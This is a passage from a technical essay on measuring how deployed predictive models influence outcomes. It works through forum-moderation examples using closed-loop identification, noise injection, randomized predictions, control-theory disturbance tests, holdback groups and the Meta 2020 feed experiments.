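The method estimates the average outcome that people with features x would have if the lender's model issued the prediction ŷ. It trains a second model to predict the outcome Y from the features X and the prediction Ŷ, so it needs logs that include the predictions.

The method fails in general when f is deterministic, because the function h(x, ŷ) = M(x, f(x)) fits the logs exactly as well as M does, even though it ignores ŷ. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give three conditions under which the method works.

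The first is randomness in the predictions. Operators may add noise to f's output, for instance to protect privacy or to measure the model's influence, so that people with the same features receive different predictions. An analyst can then work out what would happen under any new model whose predictions the old one could have given the same people. If the noise has a narrow range, the analyst can draw conclusions only about similar models. Randomness in the decision that follows the prediction can also make such estimates possible, as can measurement error in the features if the analyst knows its structure.

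The second condition is that f is more complicated than the direct effect of the features on the outcome. Suppose that Y = αX + βŶ on average, and that the analyst knows both effects to be linear, while the deployed model uses f(x) = γx² + ξx. Any other coefficients α′ and β′ that fit the logs must satisfy

α′ + β′ξ = α + βξ

β′γ = βγ

If γ is not zero, the second equation gives β′ = β, and the first then gives α′ = α. The direct effect has no curve, so any curve in the outcomes must come from the predictions. If γ is zero, only the sum α + βξ is identifiable.

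This condition requires the model to be partly wrong. If the operator retrains the model until its predictions are correct on average, then f(x) = g₁(x) + βf(x), where g₁(x) is the direct effect of x and βf(x) is the effect of the prediction. Solving for f gives f(x) = g₁(x)/(1 − β). The prediction is then a constant multiple of the direct effect, so no regression can separate the two effects. A precise thermostat causes the same difficulty, because a regression can use only the variation from its errors, which are small.

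The third condition is that the predictions are discrete, such as "approve" and "refuse", while the features are continuous. The prediction then jumps at certain feature values, and a jump in the outcome at those values must come from the prediction. To extend the result to people far from the jump, the analyst must also assume that the features and the prediction have separate, additive effects.

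Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this on American census data about income, with artificial effects of predictions added. They trained the second model on 200,000 cases from one deployed model and tested it on cases from a very different one. When the deployed model was deterministic and both it and the direct effect were linear, the second model made larger errors with the deployed model's predictions as an input than without them. When they added even a small amount of noise, added squared terms or rounded the predictions, the second model did about as well as one trained on data from the new deployment.

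If one of the conditions holds, the method can find an effect even when predictions and outcomes are uncorrelated, because it estimates M directly. But M is an average, so opposite effects on people with the same recorded features still cancel out. The analysis also assumes that predictions do not change the features and that one person's prediction does not affect another person's outcome.

### Treating the platform as a controller

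Cheng and colleagues get the missing variation from the order of events. Their model has two equations:

xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁) + g(uₜ₋₁) + ξₜ

uₜ = h(xₜ) + r(uₜ₋₁)

Here x is what users do, u is what the platform does, and ξ is outside influence. In the running example, x includes the hours a person watches in each video category, and u is the number of videos the platform recommends from each. The function g is the influence an auditor wants to measure, h is the platform's response to users, and r is the part of the platform's previous action that carries over. All four functions can be deterministic.

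On the forum, let x be visible abuse and u the strictness of the model, both as deviations from their averages:

xₜ = 0.8xₜ₋₁ − 0.6uₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

uₜ = xₜ + 0.5uₜ₋₁

Each notch of strictness removes 0.6 abusive posts per thousand the next day, but the correlation between one day's strictness and the next day's abuse is exactly zero. The model tends to be stricter on days with more abuse, and the abuse that carries over to the next day offsets what the strictness removes. Regressing each day's abuse xₜ on the previous day's abuse xₜ₋₁ and strictness uₜ₋₁ gives the correct coefficients of 0.8 and −0.6. After 100 days, the standard error of the second coefficient is about 0.16. The regression works because two days with the same visible abuse can differ in strictness, depending on how strict the model was the day before.

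Two assumptions replace random assignment. The first is that users' behaviour is subject to fresh shocks that are independent of each other and of the past. Cheng and colleagues suggest news events, economic shocks and new trends as sources. The second is that the platform's action is responsive, meaning roughly that earlier changes in users' behaviour can push the current action to any value. This rules out a platform whose action depends only on the current x.

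They prove that shocks in the two preceding periods are then enough to identify the effect. The earlier shock changes the action that carries over, and the later one changes users' behaviour separately, so every combination of the two can occur. One shock is not enough in general, but it can be if all four functions are linear and the log covers at least two earlier periods. In that case, longer logs make the remaining conditions easier to meet.

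They offer two estimators. The adjustment formula averages over the previous state of the users:

E[xₜ | do(uₜ₋₁ = u)] = Σₓ P(xₜ₋₁ = x) E[xₜ | uₜ₋₁ = u, xₜ₋₁ = x]

One estimator is undefined if some combination of u and x never occurs in the log. The other, a two-stage regression, first predicts the platform's action from users' behaviour, and users' later behaviour from their earlier behaviour. It subtracts these predictions from the observed values, then regresses the remainder of users' later behaviour on the remainder of the platform's action. This can always produce a number, even when the conditions for trusting it fail.

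The tests used a simulated recommender system with 1,000 items and 2,000 users, who rated a topic one point higher if they had seen it in their last three recommendations. Cheng and colleagues estimated what one user's average rating would be if the system recommended a particular topic. With a recommender that learned from ratings, adjusting for only one previous step was wrong in theory, because users remembered three, but it gave a usable estimate of 4.74, against a true value of about 4.76. Adjusting for all three steps left some combinations without any data after 751 steps.

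They also applied the method to American avocado sales from 2015 to 2018, treating price as the platform's action. After adjusting for the previous period, they found that higher prices were associated with about 15% lower sales. No experiment gives the true figure for comparison, and they did not test the method on a real platform's logs.

The forum example shows that this approach can find an effect that leaves no correlation. The weakest assumption in that example is that shocks are independent over time. A raid that lasts several days violates this assumption, because the strictness carried over from the first day is related to the abuse that arrives on the third. Recording the raid's size as part of x would help. Kennaway's integrating controller has the necessary carry-over, since its output is a running total, but its disturbance varies smoothly, which violates the same assumption.

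### Identifying a process while its controller is running

Engineers met this problem in factories, where they often cannot switch off a controller to study the process it regulates. Studying the process while the controller is running is called closed-loop identification. *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* (2013) explains that feedback makes the input to the process correlated with the noise, so methods designed for open-loop data, which is recorded without feedback, fail. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) describes a process whose parameters can be uniquely determined from open-loop data but not from closed-loop data.

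A forum model with no carry-over, uₜ = xₜ, shows why. Substituting this into the equation for visible abuse gives

xₜ = (0.8 − 0.6)xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ = 0.2xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

The logs would look the same on a forum where strictness did nothing and only 20% of abuse carried over. Engee's *Closed-loop identification*, a software guide, describes the same ambiguity for a simple regulator and removes it by adding an outside signal to the input. An operator who changes the forum's target for visible abuse supplies such a signal, as long as the changes are not made in response to abuse.

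Changing the controller can also make the model's effect possible to estimate. If an update halves the model's response, so that uₜ = 0.5xₜ, the coefficient on xₜ₋₁ becomes 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Let A be the carry-over of abuse and B the effect of strictness. The period before the update gives A + B = 0.2 and the period after it gives A + 0.5B = 0.5, so A = 0.8 and B = −0.6. This assumes that nothing else about the forum changed with the update.

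Pelckmans (2010) lists three strategies for using closed-loop data. The direct strategy fits the process to its recorded inputs and outputs as if there were no feedback. The indirect strategy fits the whole loop's response to an outside signal, then uses knowledge of the controller to solve for the process. The joint strategy models both inputs and outputs as results of the outside signal and noise. It also recovers the controller, but takes more computation.

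Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström show in *Identification of processes in closed loop* that the direct strategy gives correct estimates in a number of cases with feedback, and that feedback need not make it less accurate. But the direct strategy depends on an accurate model of the noise, and an outside auditor who doesn't know how raids develop may not have one. All three strategies can find an effect that leaves no correlation if there is enough outside variation. If there isn't, an auditor who cannot intervene can find the effect only if the controller has a useful structure, such as delay or carry-over.

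### Thresholds, outages, bans and staggered releases

Some variation comes from how operators run their models. For example, a score threshold treats nearly identical cases differently. Suppose posts have scores s spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model removes those above 0.5. If a post stays up, the chance that its author posts abuse again within a week is 0.1 + 0.4s, and removal lowers that chance by 0.2. Authors on each side of the threshold reoffend at an average rate of 20%, so removal and reoffending are uncorrelated. But the rate falls from 30% just below the threshold to 10% just above it, and this difference is the effect of removal.

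This is a regression discontinuity design, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare to their condition for discrete predictions. It can find an effect that leaves no correlation, provided nothing else changes at the threshold. If the forum also suspends authors whose posts score above 0.5, the jump combines the effects of removal and suspension. The comparison is also unreliable if authors know their scores and can adjust their wording. Even without these problems, the jump measures the effect only for posts that score near 0.5, and it misses any effect that removals have on other users.

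An outage removes the model for everyone at once. If visible abuse normally stays at 8 per thousand however much abuse users post, and rises to 14 when the moderation system fails for three hours, the model was probably reducing it by about 6 per thousand. Outages are especially useful for studying a control system, because the system stops making the adjustments that hid its influence. The main risk is that a surge in abuse caused the outage. A raid large enough to overload the servers would raise visible abuse anyway. A few hours are also too short to show slow effects, such as users leaving a badly moderated forum.

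A difference-in-differences comparison is possible when a ban removes a model in one place but not elsewhere, or when a staggered release introduces it to different groups on different dates. If visible abuse falls from 12 to 7 on a forum that receives the model and from 11 to 10 on one that has not yet received it, the estimated effect is (7 − 12) − (10 − 11) = −4. The estimate is correct if both forums would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption fails if the operator releases the model first where abuse is already rising, or if abusive users move from the first forum to the second. Cheng and colleagues point out that such designs still assume overlap, since they need a comparison group that did not get the treatment. There is no such group when a model is released to everybody on the same day.

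These comparisons can find an effect that leaves no correlation in ordinary operation, but the result depends on what the model replaced. If human moderators had already been keeping visible abuse at the same target level, releasing the model would not change it. The auditor would then have to measure something nobody was controlling, such as the number of removals or the number of users who left.

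### Testing for a change at a known date

A release date also lets an auditor ask whether one variable's effect on another has changed. Gavioli-Akilagun, Wood and Quinzan (2026), in *Detecting Changes in Causal Dependence with Kernels and Copulas*, propose a test for this. The null hypothesis is that the distribution of Y under do(X = x, Z = z) is the same before and after the date, where Z stands for the confounders. They assume that:

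- Y does not affect X or Z;
- X and Z include every direct cause of Y, and there are no hidden confounders;
- the same values of Z can occur before and after the date.

The test compares the dependence between X and Y before and after the date, among cases with similar Z. It replaces each value of X and Y with its rank among those cases, as a fraction between 0 and 1. The joint distribution of the two ranks is called the conditional copula. The statistic is the squared kernel distance between the copulas before and after the date, averaged over values of Z. To get a p-value, the auditor repeatedly shuffles which cases count as before and after the date, and recalculates the statistic each time.

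Using ranks removes changes that affect X or Y alone, and the kernel can detect a change in dependence even if the correlation is zero in both periods. The kernel can also detect an effect that changes sign but not strength, which some other measures of dependence miss. Gavioli-Akilagun and colleagues claim that the statistic is zero if the causal dependence stays the same and positive otherwise.

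A change in the copula between a model's strictness and abuse does not necessarily mean that the effect of strictness has changed. Suppose each notch of strictness always removes one abusive post per thousand, and other influences add noise with a standard deviation of one post per thousand. If an update raises the standard deviation of strictness from 1 notch to 3, the correlation between strictness and abuse goes from −0.71 to −0.95, so the copula changes even though the effect of a notch is the same. Conversely, if the effect and the noise both double, the copula stays the same. Model updates often change how much the outputs vary, so an alarm based on the copula may reflect only a wider or narrower range of strictness settings after an update.

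The test also needs X to vary among cases with the same Z, so it does not solve the overlap problem. It cannot detect an influence if X and Y are independent given Z both before and after the date, as in the exclusive-or example with an unrecorded coin. Shuffling also assumes that the cases are interchangeable, so the p-values can be misleading on a forum where one day's abuse carries over to the next.

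### Comparing estimates from logs with experiments

An analyst cannot confirm from logs alone that every important confounder has been recorded. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) checked estimates against an experiment that ran at the same time. In December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random 2.6% of devices in one sample. In a second sample, 4.5% of devices had the feature because their users had chosen it. The published data do not include what the feature does, so it may not involve AI.

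People who chose the feature used their computers more often and more intensively. Young and Dillon first dropped the 32% of devices whose predicted chance of having the feature was too extreme for a good comparison. They then adjusted for computer use and other characteristics with five methods, from linear regression to doubly robust estimators. A doubly robust estimator combines a model of who chooses the feature with a model of the outcome, and is consistent if either model is correct.

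The feature had a very small effect on a general measure of device performance, and on that measure all five methods' 95% confidence intervals contained the experimental result. This depended on careful fitting, since with badly tuned machine learning models the doubly robust estimate was no better than a raw comparison of users with and without the feature.

The best methods estimated a 54% decline in the outcome the feature was meant to change, while the experiment measured a 43% decline. The adjusted estimates hardly differed from the raw comparison. Young and Dillon suspect a missing confounder, because the recorded characteristics predicted this outcome little better than chance among devices with the feature.

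Sensitivity analysis, a common check, did not expose the error. It measures how strong a missing confounder would have to be to reduce an estimate to zero. For the targeted outcome, the confounder would have to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both the outcome and the use of the feature, compared with 1.3% for the general outcome. The wrong estimate looked far more robust than the right one because the effect on the targeted outcome was so large that even a serious bias could not remove it.

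The raw comparisons already had the correct sign for both outcomes, so the study tests whether adjustment can correct a biased estimate, not whether it can find an effect that the raw figures miss. An error of 11 percentage points is more serious for an auditor looking for a hidden effect than it was here, because it could hide a real effect of that size or make one appear where none exists.

Estimates for subgroups had a similar pattern. In the experiment, average effects ranged from −0.23 to −0.46 across groups of devices. In the other sample, the groups ranked in the same order, but their effects ranged from −0.41 to −0.56. An auditor could have used the logs to find out which devices the feature affected most, but not how large the effects were.

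Young and Dillon also reanalysed Robert LaLonde's 1986 comparison of a randomized job training experiment with estimates based on survey data. With one survey as the comparison group, four methods gave estimates of the earnings gain between about $1,100 and $2,400, compared with $1,761 in the experiment. With another survey, three methods estimated a gain of about $1,000 and the fourth a loss of about $1,300, compared with an experimental gain of $1,775. Overlap between trainees and survey respondents was severely limited, and the choice of method alone could change the estimate from a gain to a loss.

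## Perturbing a live model to reveal its influence

An operator can learn what a model does by changing its outputs at random while it runs, without waiting for an outage or an update. Because a random number generator chooses the changes, raids, trends and hidden confounders cannot explain their effects. The changes can range from slightly adjusting each score to replacing each prediction with a coin toss.

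### Adding noise to each prediction

Suppose a search engine's classifier predicts which results are news and has learned that news results get many clicks. If the search engine features high-scoring results, they get more clicks, and the classifier then scores them even higher. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) use this example in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* to introduce noise injection, which means adding small random changes to a live model's outputs and measuring the effects. They designed the method for large systems in which many classifiers feed into one another and nobody can list every way a prediction might affect later ones.

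One definition of feedback is the difference between the model's next prediction and the prediction it would have made if it had never published anything. Switching the model off would show the second prediction, but it is often unclear what the surrounding software should do without the model. The correlation between successive predictions does not reveal feedback, because it is nearly always strong whether or not feedback is present.

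On the forum, suppose the model gives each author a weekly score for the risk of posting abuse. Human moderators watch high-scoring authors more closely and so find more violations, which raise the next score. The operator can measure this feedback in four steps:

1. Calculate each author's score ŷ and draw a random number ν with a mean of zero.
2. Publish ŷ + ν in place of ŷ.
3. Calculate the author's next score, ŷ′, a week later.
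4. Regress ŷ′ on ν.

If feedback is linear, the next score is ŷ′ = b + β(ŷ + ν), where b is the score the author would have had without feedback. The noise ν is independent of b and ŷ, so Cov(ŷ′, ν) = β Var(ν), and regressing ŷ′ on ν gives a slope of β. With β = 0.3, authors whose published scores were 0.1 too high by chance score 0.03 higher next time, on average.

The standard error of the slope is

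SD(ŷ′) / (SD(ν) × √n)

where SD(ŷ′) is the natural spread of the next scores and n is the number of cases. With a natural spread of 0.5, noise of 0.1 and 50,000 cases, this is 0.5/(0.1 × 224), or about 0.022. A slope of 0.045 would then be two standard errors from zero. Halving the noise doubles the standard error, and the operator would need four times as many cases to make up for it.

Much of the natural spread usually comes from lasting differences between cases. If next week's scores have a standard deviation of 2 across authors, the standard error rises to 0.089. But an author's current score predicts most of the next one, so the analyst can subtract the average next score of authors with the same ŷ. If the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error falls back to 0.022. Without the subtraction, the operator would need 16 times as many authors to reach that standard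 error.

Feedback need not be linear. Moderators might watch only authors whose published scores exceed some threshold, which makes the feedback jump there. Let f(y) be the feedback that follows a published score of y, and let μ(ŷ) be the average next score of cases whose current score is ŷ. The analyst then fits

ŷ′ − μ(ŷ) = f(ŷ + ν) − f̄(ŷ) + error

where f̄(ŷ) is the average of f(ŷ + ν) over all the values the noise could have taken. Wager and colleagues use a smooth curve for f, plus a jump at a place the analyst chooses in advance. Because the equation contains only differences in f, it cannot reveal feedback that is the same for everyone. If publishing scores made moderators stricter with all authors equally, noise injection would miss it.

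Wager and colleagues tested the method on real search-engine logs, but with simulated feedback. The model was a logistic regression classifier that engineers were about to connect more closely to other predictive systems. The logs had about 100,000 data points, half for fitting the model and half for simulating feedback. The feedback came from half a dozen rules, each of which raised a feature by a random amount in the next period if that feature was already high and the published prediction was above zero. Over five simulated periods, with noise of 0.1, the method recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, even though the rules violated its assumption that feedback simply adds to the next prediction. The pilot shows that noise injection can find feedback of this kind in realistic data, but because the feedback was simulated, it doesn't show whether the search engine's real predictions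 caused any.

The operator must also withhold the raw predictions from everyone who might act on them. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) gives the example of a classifier that predicts whether a search query has commercial intent, partly from the expected cost of a click. If the advertising team fetches more candidate ads for high-scoring queries, competition between advertisers raises the cost of a click, which raises the score. If the team saw only the noisy scores, any feedback it created would pass through them, and the regression would detect it.

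Adding more noise to the published predictions makes feedback easier to measure but makes the predictions worse. Chamandy and colleagues simulated 52 weeks, with 100,000 predictions per week and a feedback slope of 0.3, and used the estimated slope to remove the feedback from later predictions. With noise of 0.1, early predictions were about as inaccurate as uncorrected ones, and the error then fell quickly but erratically. Noise of 0.7 was about right. Noise of 1.3 made early predictions poor and later ones little more stable.

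An auditor can regress any later outcome, such as whether an author leaves the forum, on ν, so noise can reveal an influence even if it does not feed back into the model's own predictions. But the slope is still an average, so opposite effects on different groups can cancel out.

### Assigning predictions at random

Replacing each prediction with a coin toss is a stronger perturbation. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes this for yes-or-no predictions and outcomes, during data collection and before any model is trained. People act on the random prediction, and the analyst records the predictions and outcomes in a two-by-two table. A chi-squared test or Fisher's exact test then compares the outcome rates after the two predictions. A real model gives different predictions to different kinds of people, which would confound this comparison. The coin toss prevents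 this because it does not depend on the person's features.

Let α₀ and α₁ be the rates of the outcome after predictions of 0 and 1. The formula for the number of cases needed in each group, at a significance level of 0.05, is

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

For rates of 0.50 and 0.52, N is about 4,800. Gower-Winter and Krempl derive the formula by putting the expected counts into the chi-squared statistic and solving for the N at which it equals 3.841, the significance threshold. They call this N a minimum for reliable detection, but at that sample size the statistic falls below the threshold by chance about half the time, so the test's power (its probability of detecting a real effect) is only about 50%. For 80% power, each group needs about 9,800 cases.

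For a given budget, they call the combinations of rates that require more cases than the budget allows "regions of indistinguishability". For rates on either side of 50%, the limits are:

| Cases per group | Smallest difference that satisfies the formula | Smallest difference with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.9 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

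A given relative change is harder to detect when the outcome is rare. By the formula, detecting an increase from 50% to 60% takes 190 cases per group, but detecting the same relative increase from 1% to 1.2% takes about 20,900.

Gower-Winter and Krempl also added artificial effects to six public data sets. In one set of simulations, a prediction could change an outcome only if it was wrong, as Adam and colleagues assumed about intensive care. Random assignment detected these effects more consistently than a test based on the one Adam and colleagues proposed. That test compares the share of bad outcomes a model correctly predicts before deployment with the share it correctly predicts afterward. An accurate deployed model makes few mistakes, so it causes few effects for the older test to detect, whereas a coin toss is wrong half the time. The comparison is approximate because Gower-Winter and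 Krempl had to rebuild the older test from a written description.

Because no real data set made for studying such effects could be found, the test was run on records from the fashion shopping site ZOZOTOWN, which had shown some recommended items in random positions. An item's position, left or right, stood in for the prediction, and a click was the outcome. The test found an effect in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was tiny, with a correlation of 0.004 between position and clicks, and the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records. This shows that the test works on real logs, though it used an item's position on the page rather than a prediction about the shopper.

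The women's result also doesn't show that position had no effect on them. Gower-Winter and Krempl nevertheless treat the women's data as a case with no effect when they measure false alarms. Elsewhere they acknowledge that the test can establish an influence but cannot rule one out if the effect differs between people. In the earlier example of newcomers and veterans, both rates would be 50%, and the formula would divide by zero. If the records do not show the groups, an analyst has to estimate how outcomes depend on both features and predictions. Gower-Winter and Krempl note that methods for this are sensitive to modelling choices.

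Predictions may also change which cases arrive later. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) describes a test for this, in which a checkerboard pattern replaces the model's predictions. On the forum, an operator could divide authors into bands by account age, label alternate bands "abusive" and "not abusive", and swap the labels after a set period. If the "abusive" label makes authors post more abuse, abusive posts will become more common in whichever bands have that label. Swapping the labels helps distinguish this effect from a trend that happens to affect some bands.

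### Why a controller can hide the perturbation

If the moderation model holds visible abuse at a target, it will counteract an auditor's perturbation as it counteracts everything else. Take Kennaway's integrating controller and add a perturbation ν, so that visible abuse is

P = O + D + ν

where O is the model's output and D is the disturbance. The perturbation enters the equation in the same way as D. Suppose the controller's constant k, which sets how fast it corrects errors, is 1 per hour, everything is steady, and the auditor starts restoring removed posts so as to add 3 abusive posts per thousand. After t hours, visible abuse is above its target by 3e^(−t), and the model's output has changed by −3(1 − e^(−t)):

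| Time since the perturbation began | Change in visible abuse | Change in the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.00 | 0 |
| 1 hour | +1.10 | −1.90 |
| 3 hours | +0.15 | −2.85 |
| Average over the first day | +0.13 | −2.88 |

An auditor who draws a new perturbation each day and regresses daily visible abuse on it gets a slope of about 0.04. Regressing the model's output on the same perturbation gives a slope of about −0.96. The perturbation barely shows in visible abuse, where the auditor would naturally look, because the model changes its output to offset it. That change in output is evidence of the model's influence.

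Fast perturbations give the opposite result. If the auditor draws a new value every minute, the model has no time to respond before the next draw, and the slope for visible abuse is about 0.99. With hourly draws it is 0.63. An auditor could therefore report nearly any slope between 0 and 1 for the same forum, depending on how long each perturbation lasted. Fast draws measure the effect of the model's output on visible abuse before any correction, and slow draws measure the effect that remains after correction.

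The perturbation must also be common to the whole forum. Wager and colleagues draw separate noise for every case, and the average of 10,000 such draws has only a hundredth of the standard deviation of a single draw. Separate noise can show whether removing a post changes its author's later behaviour, but it would barely perturb the overall level of abuse, so the controller would have almost nothing to counteract. Common noise does perturb that level, but it provides only one draw per period, however many posts there are. If arriving abuse has a day-to-day standard deviation of 10 posts per thousand and the daily perturbation has a standard deviation of 3, the slope for the model's output has a standard error of about 0.33 after 100 independent days.

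Kennaway also points out that an experimenter who tries to set the controlled variable must either overpower the controller, which puts the system in a state unlike its normal one, or fail to set the variable and merely add another disturbance. An auditor who writes do(P = 10) in an analysis plan may only add a disturbance, without holding P at 10.

### Powers's test for the controlled variable

Resistance to a disturbance can be evidence of control. Perceptual control theory, a psychological theory developed by William Powers, holds that organisms act to keep what they perceive near chosen levels. In *The Nature of Robots*, Powers (1979) describes a simple experiment for finding what a person is controlling. It assumes that behaviour results from both a person's actions and unpredictable disturbances, so the actions must vary to keep the result the same. According to *The Psychologist*,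 the theory predicts no reliable statistical relation between input and output when control is good, so researchers have to disturb the input to find out what is controlled.

The test starts with a guess about which variable is controlled. The researcher then applies a disturbance that should move the variable. *To Mix or Not To Mix?* explains that if the person cancels its effect, this supports the guess, and if the variable moves freely, the researcher rejects the guess and tries another. Kennaway adds that the researcher should also look for something that changes to oppose the disturbance, which may be the controller's action.

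*Living Control Systems* uses the knee-jerk reflex as an example. A tap below the knee stretches the thigh muscle, and the muscle contracts to undo the stretch. On this account, the kick is a correction that keeps the muscle's length near a set level, although it looks like a simple response to a stimulus.

Suppose a separate spam filter on the forum stops 6 abusive posts per thousand before they reach the moderation model, and the auditor has the filter switched off for a week. Without any correction, visible abuse would rise from 8 per thousand to 14. If it rises only to 8.2 while the model's removals go up by 5.8, something is holding visible abuse down, probably those removals.

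The model may be keeping the number of user reports constant, rather than the amount of visible abuse. The two normally rise and fall together, so the auditor needs a disturbance that affects only one of them. Hiding the report button from a random half of users halves the reports without changing what anyone sees. If the model is controlling reports, it will become more lenient until they return to their old level, by which time visible abuse will have roughly doubled to 16. If it is controlling visible abuse, it will not react.

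If a variable stays steady after a disturbance, that is evidence of control only if the disturbance could have moved it. The spam filter might have stopped working months ago, in which case switching it off would have no effect for the model to correct. The auditor can check this with a brief disturbance. If visible abuse jumps when the filter goes off and returns to 8 over the next few hours, the auditor has seen both the effect and its correction.

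Kennaway specifies that the controller must be able to handle the disturbance's size and speed. If the auditor switched the spam filter off for only a minute, visible abuse would rise by nearly 6, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that nothing was controlling it. A disturbance that is too large can mislead in the same way. If the strictest setting can remove only 15 more posts per thousand than the current one, a disturbance of 20 raises visible abuse by 5, however well the model normally works. Kennaway also warns that when several controllers work together at different speeds, as when staff also adjust the model's target, fast disturbances produce correlations that are merely confusing.

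The location of the disturbance also matters. Kennaway points out that a candle next to a room's thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, because the thermostat senses only its own temperature. If the moderation model measured abuse in the forum's largest section and applied one level of strictness everywhere, test posts in that section would reduce abuse in the others by making the model stricter. An auditor who looked only at the other sections might conclude that the test posts deterred abuse.

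### Freezing the model

An auditor can also freeze the model's output at a fixed value instead of disturbing the forum. Visible abuse then varies as much as arriving abuse. If arriving abuse has a standard deviation of 10 posts per thousand, freezing the output of a model that works as well as Kennaway's simulated controller would raise the standard deviation of visible abuse from 0.43 to 10.

If the auditor locks the output at its usual average, visible abuse still averages 8 over a long freeze, because the quiet days offset the raids. A comparison of means would find no effect, even though the model had been preventing almost all the variation. The auditor has to compare the spread or look at raid days separately.

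A disturbance shows whether anything on the forum keeps visible abuse steady, but that could be the model, human moderators or users who report abuse more often when they see more of it. Freezing the model shows what happens without its adjustments, so using both methods tests whether the model is responsible. If turning off the spam filter raises visible abuse by 6 when the model is frozen but by only 0.2 when it is running, the model was making the correction. If abuse rises by 0.2 in both cases, something else can make the correction without the model.

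A long freeze can change the forum. Moderators may take over the model's work, and users may leave after an uncontrolled raid. The auditor then learns what happens when everyone adapts to a frozen model. This is useful for deciding whether to retire the model, but less useful for understanding what it did last month.

### Holdback groups and costs to users

An operator who expects to keep using a model can withhold its action from a randomly chosen holdback group. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose the same arrangement for retraining a risk score. Part of the population receives no interventions guided by the score, so its outcomes are unaffected by the score and can be used to train the next version. An auditor can also compare that group's outcomes with everyone else's to estimate the score's average effect.

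In the earlier cardiac example, doctors treated 200 high-risk patients after an alert, lowering their risk of an arrest from 0.50 to 0.05. If the hospital had withheld the alert for a random 20 of them, it would expect 10 arrests among those 20 and 9 among the other 180. This difference would clearly show the alert's effect, even though the alert and the arrest rate were independent in the ordinary records. But about 9 more patients would have had an arrest than if the hospital had sent every alert.

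An operator who suspects a small benefit may do more harm by measuring it than one who suspects a large benefit, because smaller effects take more people to detect. For rates near 50% and a test with 80% power, each of two equal groups needs about 3.92/d² people, where d is the effect. Withholding a beneficial model from one group therefore causes about 3.92/d extra bad outcomes, which is 39 for an effect of 10 percentage points, 196 for 2 points and 392 for 1 point.

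The size of a holdback group for retraining involves a similar trade-off. A small group makes the new score less accurate for everyone else, and a large one withholds the score from more people. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total harm can grow as slowly as N^(2/3) in a population of N. For example, suppose that going without the score harms each of the m people in the holdback group by a, and that errors in the new score harm everyone else by b/√m each. The total harm is then roughly am + bN/√m. This is lowest when m is proportional to N^(2/3), and the total then grows at the same rate. If the best group is 100 people in a population of 1,000, it is 10,000 in a population of 1,000,000, so the share falls from 10% to 1%. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues demonstrate their method on a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

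A model that holds an average at a target can distort a holdback comparison. Suppose 20 abusive posts per thousand arrive, and the model filters each reader's view separately to keep average visible abuse at 8 across all readers. If 5% of readers get no filtering, they see 20, and the model has to lower the figure for everyone else to 7.4. The groups then differ by 12.6, although the model reduces abuse by only 12 when it filters for every reader. With 30% of readers in the holdback group, the others see 2.9 and the difference is 17.1. The operator can prevent this by excluding the holdback group from the average that the model controls. If the model removes posts for everybody at once, no reader can be in a holdback group, and withholding moderation from some authors exposes all readers to their abuse.

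Noise injection usually disrupts users less. If posts' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the model removes those above 0.5, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 reverses about 4% of decisions. Those reversals mostly affect posts near the threshold, where the decision was least certain anyway, but the auditor learns the effect of removal only for such posts.

Random assignment reverses half of all decisions, including the obvious ones. If 5% of posts are abusive, an experiment with 4,800 posts in each group would remove about 4,560 harmless posts and leave up about 240 abusive ones. It would still have only a 50% chance of detecting a difference between 0.50 and 0.52. In medicine, random assignment could mean choosing at random who receives palliative care. Gower-Winter and Krempl conclude that if an effect is subtle and experiments are too costly or unethical, it may be wrong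 to deploy a model unless some other method can detect the effect. They add that methods without interventions tend to need more data.

Powers's test exposes readers to little extra abuse when control is good, because the model cancels the disturbance. But to offset 6 extra abusive posts per thousand, the model has to become stricter, so it also removes more of authors' harmless posts. Freezing the model avoids those extra removals but leaves readers more exposed to any raid that arrives in the meantime, because the model can't become stricter in response.

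## Randomized experiments on people who use deployed systems

A platform's records contain clicks and removals, but not opinions. To find out whether a model changes what people think, researchers randomly assign users to different versions of a system and survey them weeks or months later. Much of this work concerns social media feeds, in which an algorithm chooses and orders the posts each user sees.

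### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US presidential election, academics and researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran three experiments on consenting users. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons and could not censor the findings, according to University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. Each experiment changed one feature of the feed for three months. On Facebook, the differences from the standard feed were:

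| Treatment | What people saw | What people thought or knew |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, instead of the algorithm's order | 15.2% more political content, 68.8% more from untrustworthy sources, 43% less uncivil content | No significant change in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes |
| No reshared posts | Less than half as much political news, 30.6% less from untrustworthy sources | Less knowledge of the news, no significant change in polarization |
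| About a third less content from politically like-minded sources | More content from the other side, less uncivil language | No measurable change in eight attitudes |

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) describe the first experiment in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. One hypothesis was that the chronological feed would make people less polarized on political issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. The third experiment, with 23,377 participants, measured eight attitudes, including ideological extremity, belief in false claims and affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other). *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes the null results for these attitudes as precisely estimated.

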